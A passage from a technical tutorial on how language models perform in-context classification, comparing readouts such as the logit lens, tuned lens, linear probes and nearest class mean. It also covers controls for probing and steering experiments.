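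The order reversed when the task was to write a positive or negative film review in up to 30 words. A language model rated the reviews for sentiment and coherence, and the vector from learning heads did best. This task has no fixed set of labels to recognise, so knowing the label words can't account for success.

Papers such as *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) evaluate such vectors by accuracy. That paper considers a task vector formed if inserting it brings the model's performance above its level without examples and close to its level with them. This test doesn't establish that the vector contains the mapping from texts to labels. With ordinary labels, the vector may only have to make the model output one of them, as the constant shift that Choraria and colleagues added to film reviews seems to do.

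Swapping the labels would be a harder test, because prompts with ordinary and swapped labels contain the same two label words but call for opposite answers. A vector that only promotes those words would fail on one of the two prompts. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt. If so, the task vector could differ between the two prompts if each example contributed a vector combining its text with its label, but not if each contributed only its label word, since the sum would then be the same in both.

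### Arbitrary and swapped labels

In their follow-up, Yang and colleagues report that removing the recognition heads has little effect when the examples use "0" and "1" instead of "negative" and "positive". Removing the learning heads does about as much damage with either set of labels. They take this as evidence that the two functions are independent. It also suggests that the recognition heads are tied to particular words, because a head that copied whatever labels the prompt contained would matter just as much for "0" and "1".

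Gao and Gao found a related difference in Qwen3-4B, where 110 additional heads mattered when the labels were meaningful words. With arbitrary symbols, these heads attended to much the same places but barely affected the answer. In LLaMA-2-70B, "@" and "#" appear long after "positive", perhaps because fewer heads can turn an arbitrary symbol into an output.

With meaningful labels, one can also measure how far the model follows the examples and how far it follows the words. Gao and Gao ran prompts with twelve examples on four distinctions, one of them implied sentiment, with the labels in their ordinary roles and then swapped. If the examples contribute $R$ to the margin and the meaning of the words contributes $P$, then

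$$M_{\text{ordinary}} = R + P, \qquad M_{\text{swapped}} = R - P,$$

where the correct label in each case is the one that the examples call for. Half the sum of the two margins gives $R$, and half the difference gives $P$:

| Model | Ordinary labels | Swapped labels | From the examples ($R$) | From word meaning ($P$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
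| Qwen3-4B | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

In the 4B model, the correct label is about 220 times as probable as the other label when the labels are ordinary, but only 1.4 times as probable when they are swapped. The heads that match examples to the new text carry much of $R$, while $P$ mostly reaches the output by other routes. A model can therefore retrieve the right label from swapped examples and still give the wrong answer, because the ordinary meaning of the words favors the other label.

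Some heads also lower the scores of labels in the prompt. Removing 24 heads that do this to the most recent label in Qwen3-4B raised the margin on invented labels by 1.39, nearly tripling it. The combined effect of heads that suppress word meaning grows with model size, from 1.7 in the 0.6B model to 4.0 in the 8B model. Gao and Gao connect this to the larger models' better performance on swapped labels. But $R$ also grows with model size, and we can't tell from four models in one family which of the two explains it.

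### When induction heads keep the labels out

The opening prompt is difficult because it uses each label only once. With invented labels, Gao and Gao report about 20% correct answers with one example per class, 60% to 80% with two and 96% with six. When no label repeats, the heads that should read the labels attend mostly to the first token of the prompt and copy nothing useful. A signal that some label has repeated shifts their attention to the labels. In Qwen3-4B, adding the direction of this signal to prompts without repeats raised the margin, while adding random directions of the same length did not.

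A model with examples in its prompt might still name no label, possibly because no label in the prompt repeats. Some models depend on repetition more than others. When no label repeated, Qwen3-4B named a label in 10% of cases and Llama-3.2-3B in 67%.

In Llama-3.2-3B, removing the sixteen heads that scored highest on a general induction test raised the margin by about 1, the opposite of the expected effect. These heads had kept the label-reading heads' attention on the first token. This result seems to conflict with the collapse that Yang and colleagues saw in every model.

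The two studies removed different kinds of heads, though. Yang and colleagues selected heads that attend to the labels in classification prompts, while Gao and Gao selected these sixteen by a generic induction score. The margin also ignores every token except the two labels, so it can rise without the model naming a label more often. Still, the Llama result shows that a high induction score isn't enough to conclude that a head helps produce the label.

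### When no example has the right label

Yang and colleagues repeated the ablations on their questions about famous people's professions, such as "Taylor Swift is a:". The prompts contained no example of the correct profession, so the model couldn't copy the answer. Removing the previous-token heads lowered LLaMA-2-70B's accuracy from 57.78% to 1.11%, or one correct answer for 90 names, and removing the induction heads lowered it to 37.78%.

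They conclude that previous-token heads matter more than induction heads when the right label is missing, the reverse of the usual result. This holds in only three of their seven models, and in one of those the difference is two names. In LLaMA-2-13B and Gemma-2B, removing either group of heads reduced accuracy to zero. In Llama-3-8B, removing the induction heads reduced accuracy more.

Induction heads can still help here if the unembedding vectors of "writer", "athlete" and "singer" share a component. Copying "writer" and "athlete" then also makes "singer" more likely relative to words that aren't professions, and the model can use what it knows about the person to choose among the professions. LLaMA-2-70B may keep much of its accuracy without these heads because "is a:" already suggests a profession, whereas "Sentiment:" can be continued in many ways.

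## Reading classification labels from intermediate layers

When a model's hidden states separate the classes but the model outputs the wrong label word, a researcher with access to those states can read the label from an earlier layer instead. The common methods for doing this can give very different accuracies on the same hidden states.

### Four readouts

Researchers can use the logit lens, the tuned lens or a linear probe to read a label from $h$, the hidden state after layer $\ell$ at the last colon. The logit lens's choice between two label words depends only on the position of $h$ along the label-difference direction $d$. The tuned lens first transforms $h$ with a matrix and a constant shift, which researchers fit once per layer on ordinary text, and its choice then depends only on the position of the transformed state along $d$.

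*Nearest class mean* uses labelled states, as a linear probe does, but it needs no optimisation:

1. Take a few labelled texts from each class, put each into the same kind of prompt as the new texts, and record $h$ at layer $\ell$.
2. Average the states of each class $c$ to get its mean $\mu_c$.
3. For a new text, record $h$ and assign the class whose mean is nearest, which is the $c$ with the smallest $\|h - \mu_c\|$.

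With two classes, this is the same as the difference-in-means classifier with its threshold halfway between the means.

In the earlier example with four hidden states, the classes differed only in the second coordinate and $d$ was $(1, 0)$, so classifying by the label words was correct for two of the four. Moving the threshold along $d$ doesn't help, because both classes have the same two values along $d$. The class means are $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, and assigning each state to the nearest mean classifies all four correctly.

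A tuned lens would also get all four right if its matrix added half of the second coordinate to the first, as the later layer in that example does. But if the prompt swaps the labels, the later layer has to subtract instead. A single linear map can't do both, so a tuned lens will probably read the label words in their ordinary sense. Computing class means from prompts with the swapped labels avoids this problem.

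| Readout | What it needs | When it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Only the label words | The classes differ in other directions than $d$ |
| Tuned lens | Unlabelled text, to fit a map for each layer | The prompt gives the label words a new meaning |
| Linear probe | Labelled hidden states | It fits chance patterns or irrelevant differences between the classes |
| Nearest class mean | A few labelled hidden states per class | Large unrelated variation lies partly along the difference in means |

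Nearest class mean therefore doesn't use all the available separation between classes. In the example with truth and formality, the difference in means classified four of six states correctly, while logistic regression classified all six correctly.

High logit-lens accuracy is more informative about the model than high probe accuracy, as Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) point out in *Overthinking the Truth*. It shows that the correct answer already lies along a direction that the model uses in its last step.

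### Class means instead of label words

In *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning*, Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024) tested nearest class mean, which they call Hidden Calibration, on ten classification datasets. They used six models, from GPT2-XL to a Llama 2 model with 34 billion parameters. They read the last layer's hidden state, from which the model computes its answer, and computed each class mean from 16 labelled texts.

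They compared it with the label words alone, with three corrections that shift or rescale the label words' probabilities, and with two methods that classify texts by the probabilities of the whole vocabulary. They measured performance by macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and weights all classes equally.

Nearest class mean beat the strongest alternative by roughly 20% and the plain label words by up to about 100%. These are relative gains. In one setting, GPT2-XL's average score was 23.34 with label words, 42.29 with the best alternative and 49.18 with class means. The differences were larger on TREC, a dataset with six types of question, with four examples in each prompt:

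| Model | Label words | Best correction of label words | Nearest mean of vocabulary probabilities | Nearest mean of hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 13.02 | 14.44 | 23.46 | 55.91 |
| OPT-2.7B | 15.85 | 17.31 | 33.80 | 61.14 |
| Llama 2 7B | 23.12 | 23.72 | 49.18 | 64.90 |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.79 | 20.28 | 46.12 | 71.59 |
| Llama 2 13B | 23.22 | 23.56 | 56.79 | 75.64 |
| Llama 2 34B | 21.13 | 23.23 | 53.03 | 68.39 |

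These scores for label words are low because the classes are mostly separate in directions that the label words don't use. The 0.24% that Yang and colleagues found without examples has a different cause. Cho and colleagues choose only among the label words, so a model can't fail by ranking a line break first. Bias towards one label isn't the main problem, since correcting such biases gains at most 3.5 points.

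Cho and colleagues checked this by projecting the hidden states of two classes onto the direction each method uses and measuring how much the two distributions overlap. If the classes are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is half the overlap, so an overlap of 0.6 means at least 30% errors for any threshold. The overlap was much larger for the label words than for the class means.

In OPT-2.7B, adding examples to the prompt reduced the overlap for the class means but not for the label words. The reduction fits the higher capacity that Kirsanov and colleagues measured, since states of the same class moved closer together. The label-word result is harder to reconcile with Yang and colleagues' finding that more examples improve alignment. Their results are mainly for LLaMA-2-70B, so model size may explain the difference.

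The comparison with plain label words is not entirely fair, because the class means for TREC are computed from 96 labelled questions that aren't used with label words. But classifying by the nearest mean of vocabulary probabilities uses the same labels, and hidden states still score 15 to 32 points higher. Cho and colleagues' explanation is that the probabilities are computed from the hidden state, so they can't contain more information about the text. This is true, but the unembedding loses little or no information, because a vocabulary is usually much larger than the hidden state. A more likely reason is that distances between lists of probabilities depend almost entirely on the few most probable tokens.

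The means don't transfer well to other datasets. In OPT-2.7B, means from restaurant reviews improved on the label words by 21 points when used on laptop reviews, and means from laptop reviews improved on them by 29 points when used on restaurant reviews. Each dataset's own means gained 37 to 39 points. Between financial news and tweets, which have the same three labels, means from the other dataset did slightly worse than the label words. The number of examples in the prompt can also matter. On a dataset of poems, means from prompts without examples gave almost no gain on prompts with one example, while means from one-example prompts gained 21 points.

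Rare classes are another weakness. On a hate-speech dataset where one of four classes covers 87% of the texts, always predicting that class gives a macro F1 of about 23. Nearest class mean scored between 20.06 and 29.94 depending on the model, so it did worse than this baseline on some models.

### Removing noise before using the label words

Label words can also become more accurate without any labelled data. Yang and colleagues subtract the average hidden state $\bar h$ of a layer, find the ten directions along which the remaining states vary most, and discard everything outside them:

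$$\tilde h = \bar h + V V^\top (h - \bar h),$$

where the columns of $V$ are the ten directions. They then apply the unembedding to $\tilde h$. In LLaMA-2-70B, this raised accuracy by more than 10% in some layers, especially those just after alignment starts to rise.

Suppose the direction in which the states vary most adds 1 or −1 to the difference between two label words' scores, depending on the class, and each of 100 minor directions adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The combined noise has a standard deviation of $0.2\sqrt{100} = 2$, so the higher-scoring label word is correct only about 69% of the time. Discarding the minor directions removes this noise and makes every prediction correct.

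This works only if the class difference is among the ten largest sources of variation. It also keeps $\bar h$, so if all the texts share a preference for some other token, it can't remove that preference.

Yang and colleagues developed the method to test their account of the layers after alignment starts to rise. They compared the main directions of each layer with those of the next and used the unembedding to find tokens associated with the directions that persisted or disappeared. Most of these layers kept directions associated with the label words and dropped unrelated ones. The last few did the opposite, and logit-lens accuracy fell slightly.

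They connect this with earlier evidence that late layers tend to encode frequent, uninformative tokens. Many continuations can follow a colon in ordinary text, so the last layers of a model trained to predict such text may promote tokens unrelated to the task. Labels read from a few layers before the end can then be more accurate than the model's output.

### False examples

The late layers can lower accuracy much more when the examples in the prompt have false labels. Halawi and colleagues studied this in 11 models on 14 datasets, which included sentiment, hate speech and news topics. In each prompt they changed the labels consistently, for instance by labeling every positive review "negative" and every negative review "positive". They still counted the true label of the new text as correct.

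Halawi and colleagues adjusted for label bias by comparing each text's label probability with those of other texts. Suppose two positive reviews give "positive" a probability of 0.9 and 0.8, and two negative ones give it 0.7 and 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 classifies all four as positive, while a threshold at the median, 0.75, classifies all four correctly. The method assumes that the classes are equally common, which the researchers ensured.

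With 40 examples, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 points lower with false labels than with true ones. It was 15 points lower with random labels and 12 points lower when half of the labels were false. The errors were largely imitation, since on tasks with more than two classes, GPT-J chose the specific false label that matched the pattern in the examples about twice as often with 40 examples as with none.

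Halawi and colleagues then applied the logit lens at every layer. Accuracy was similar with true and false labels up to a certain depth, then tended to keep rising with true labels and to fall with false ones. They define the *critical layer* as the depth at which this accuracy gap first reaches half its final size. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, it was between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. In Llama-2-7B, it was between layers 13 and 17.

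In all 11 models, some earlier layer gave a higher average accuracy than the full model when the labels were false. Halawi and colleagues call this *overthinking*. For three of the models, they report the average accuracies when the later layers add nothing to the residual stream:

| Model | Layers kept | False labels, full model | False labels, early readout | True labels, full model | True labels, early readout |
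|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 30 of 48 | 41.97% | 44.63% | 54.19% | 53.68% |
| GPT-J | 16 of 28 | 37.42% | 47.72% | 65.54% | 64.00% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32 of 44 | 45.19% | 46.06% | 61.68% | 62.15% |

Early readout recovers 37% of the loss from false labels in GPT-J, 22% in GPT2-XL and 5% in GPT-NeoX. The standard errors are about 1.5 points, so only GPT-J's gain is clearly larger than the noise. The prompt's format also matters. With false labels, GPT-J's accuracy rose and then fell in ten of 15 formats for film reviews.

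In GPT-J, removing only the attention heads in the late layers gave 47.58%, almost the same as removing the layers entirely, while removing only the MLPs gave 37.97%. Halawi and colleagues therefore looked for late heads that attend to the labels of examples from the same class as the new text. They chose the five strongest using a toy task with prompts such as "onions: plant/vegetable". Removing these five, about 1% of the model's heads, closed 39% of the accuracy gap between true and false labels on the 14 other datasets and lowered accuracy with true labels by 1.3 points.

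These heads resemble the class-matching heads that Gao and Gao later found. Such heads make in-context learning from correct labels possible, but they also copy labeling mistakes.

When Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" in film-review prompts, early readout was no better than chance on prompts with reversed labels. So with the ordinary words, early readout recovers the review's sentiment according to their usual meaning. In Gao and Gao's terms, the contribution of word meaning is already visible at that depth, and the contribution of the examples appears later. If a user deliberately redefines the labels, the late layers give the answer the user wants and early readout gives the wrong one.

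### Selecting answers with fifty labelled questions

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) use intermediate hidden states to choose between written answers to multiple-choice questions, rather than between label words. They give the model a question followed by one candidate answer and take the hidden state at the last token, rescaled to length 1. For each of fifty labelled questions, they subtract the average state of the wrong answers from the state of the correct one. The average of these differences is the *correctness direction*. For a new question, they choose the candidate whose state has the largest dot product with this direction.

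They selected the layer on a fifth of the held-out questions and measured accuracy on the rest. The best layers were 56% to 70% of the way through the five models they tested. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the three smallest models gave these results:

| Model | Most probable answer text | Answer state minus no-answer state | Correct minus wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.0% | 26.1% | 44.7% |
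| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 35.1% | 61.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 44.4% | 27.6% | 66.5% |

The middle method subtracts the hidden state for the question without an answer. The resulting differences are more consistent across questions than those of the correctness direction, but the method is less accurate than choosing the most probable text. The differences are mostly the effect of adding any answer at all, so their consistency does not mean that they separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

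A logistic probe trained on the same fifty questions came within 2.1 points of the correctness direction in every comparison. This partly fills a gap left by Cho and colleagues, who didn't compare class means with a trained probe. With so few labelled examples, the choice between class means and a trained probe seems to matter little.

The largest gains were on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Accuracy was 72.1% to 81.2%, compared with 28.7% to 39.5% for choosing the most probable answer. This baseline is weak because an answer's probability also depends on its length and wording. True answers in the dataset may also differ in style from false ones, for example by being more cautious, and a direction fitted to fifty of them could reflect that difference. Scoring the answers without their questions would show how much of the accuracy comes from style.

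The directions from ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA were almost perpendicular in two of the models, and the ARC direction didn't transfer to TruthfulQA. Armstrong and colleagues take this as evidence for independent kinds of correctness. The angle between the directions adds little evidence beyond the failed transfer, since Ying and colleagues found cosine similarities near zero even between probes that transfer almost perfectly.

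### Perfect accuracy for the wrong reason

An accurate readout shows that the hidden states of the classes differ, but the difference may be unrelated to the concept. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with Qwen3-14B. The study took 250 questions from each of three datasets, which it labelled as deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning. A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 predicted these labels with 100% accuracy.

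However, the deductive, inductive and abductive questions each came from a different dataset, so a probe that separates the types of reasoning also separates the datasets, and it could rely on vocabulary, topic or layout. The abductive questions had two possible answers and the others had four, but the probe didn't rely only on this difference, since it remained nearly perfect on the two datasets with four options.

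Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to remove the effects of the dataset, the number of options and the length of the model's response from the hidden states. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. They conclude that format explains all of the separation, but the test can't establish that. Removing the effect of the dataset gives all three groups almost the same average state, so a linear probe can't separate them even if the model also represents types of reasoning. They acknowledge that the procedure may remove genuine information. The experiment does show that this design can't distinguish reasoning from format. A better test would compare types of reasoning within one dataset.

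A control task with random labels doesn't reveal this problem. Shuffling the labels breaks their connection with format as well as with reasoning, so a probe that relies on either one will be more accurate on the true labels. The probe in this study would have looked excellent by that standard, and it passed a permutation test with $p < 0.0002$.

For sentiment, the equivalent check is to predict the label from only the review's length, source and punctuation. If those features give 70% accuracy, a probe accuracy of 75% is weak evidence that the probe detects sentiment.

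### Choosing the best layer

Random labels do help measure how much a search over layers inflates a result. Vicidomini randomly swapped "true" and "false" within each of his 45 pairs of common facts in Qwen2.5-1.5B, then repeated the entire analysis, including the choice of the best of 29 layers. Over 200 repetitions, the best layer had an average AUROC of 0.588, and 5% of the repetitions exceeded 0.664. The real labels gave 0.938, so the result was not due to the search. An AUROC of 0.62 from the same procedure would not have distinguished the real labels from random ones, even though it is above 0.5.

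He also kept both statements of a pair in the same part of the data, because a probe trained on one could otherwise use their shared topic to classify the other. Another check used the embeddings, before any layer has processed the text. When both statements end with a full stop, their last tokens are identical, so the AUROC there must be 0.5. Without the full stop, it averaged 0.534 across six models.

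A separate validation set avoids the inflation, but a small one can lead to a poor choice of layer. In Llama-3.2-1B, Armstrong and colleagues selected layer 9, where the correctness direction was 44.7% accurate, although it was 53.2% accurate at layer 12.

### Layers that decode well but steer poorly

The best layer for reading a label may not be the best layer for changing it. Suppose that attention heads in layer 15 copy a review's sentiment from its full stop to the last colon. The hidden state at the full stop may still separate the reviews by sentiment at layer 20, but changing it at that layer is too late to affect what those heads copy.

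Steering can also work in a model that has no representation of sentiment. Ignoring normalisation, adding $\alpha d$ to the final hidden state increases the logit gap between the two label words by $\alpha\|d\|^2$ in every prompt. Steering in the last layer is therefore poor evidence for a concept direction.

Sahoo and colleagues steered Qwen3-14B at layer 32, where their probe was perfect, using the difference between the average states of two types of reasoning. The model then correctly answered 40.0% of the questions it had previously got wrong, compared with an average of 31.7% for random directions of the same length. Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well, which gives $p = 0.286$. Since they tested at most 15 questions, this is weak evidence that the direction has no effect. Steering experiments need random controls because, without them, a result like this 40.0% would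 look like a success.

Jayabahu's game gives a clearer case, since the probe that decoded the flag perfectly had almost no effect on the reward-trained model's answers.

Timing also matters in diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over many steps. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) found that in one such model the topic settles within the first 2% of the steps, while sentiment emerges over about 20%. Concentrating the steering on the steps where an attribute was forming balanced control and text quality better than steering equally at every step. Because this result concerns steps rather than layers, it only suggests that the same may hold across a transformer's layers.

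### A procedure for choosing a layer, a readout and controls

1. **Decide what the readout is for.** Nearest class mean or a regularised probe is suitable for predicting labels. For a claim about how close the model is to answering, use the logit lens, and report its accuracy both among the label words and over the whole vocabulary.
2. **Divide the labelled texts into three parts**, for fitting, for choosing the layer and for the final test. Keep paired or closely related texts in the same part, and use the same prompt format and number of examples throughout.
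3. **Compare the readouts at every layer.** If class means work and label words don't, try a new threshold for the label words. An improvement points to label bias, and no improvement suggests that the classes differ in another direction. If a probe works much better than class means, unrelated variation is probably interfering.
4. **Choose the layer and settings on the second part of the data and run the final test once.** If several neighbouring layers do about equally well, one from the middle of that range is safer than an isolated peak.
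5. **Shuffle the labels and repeat everything, including the choice of layer.** Compare the real result with the distribution of shuffled results, not with 50%.
6. **Look for simpler explanations.** Try to predict the labels from length, source and format, and apply the readout to the embeddings. Then test it on another dataset and on prompts with swapped labels, without refitting it.
7. **Test causal claims separately.** Steer or patch at several layers and compare the effects with those of random directions of the same length. Choose the layer for steering by its effect on a separate set of prompts, since probe accuracy may point to the wrong one.
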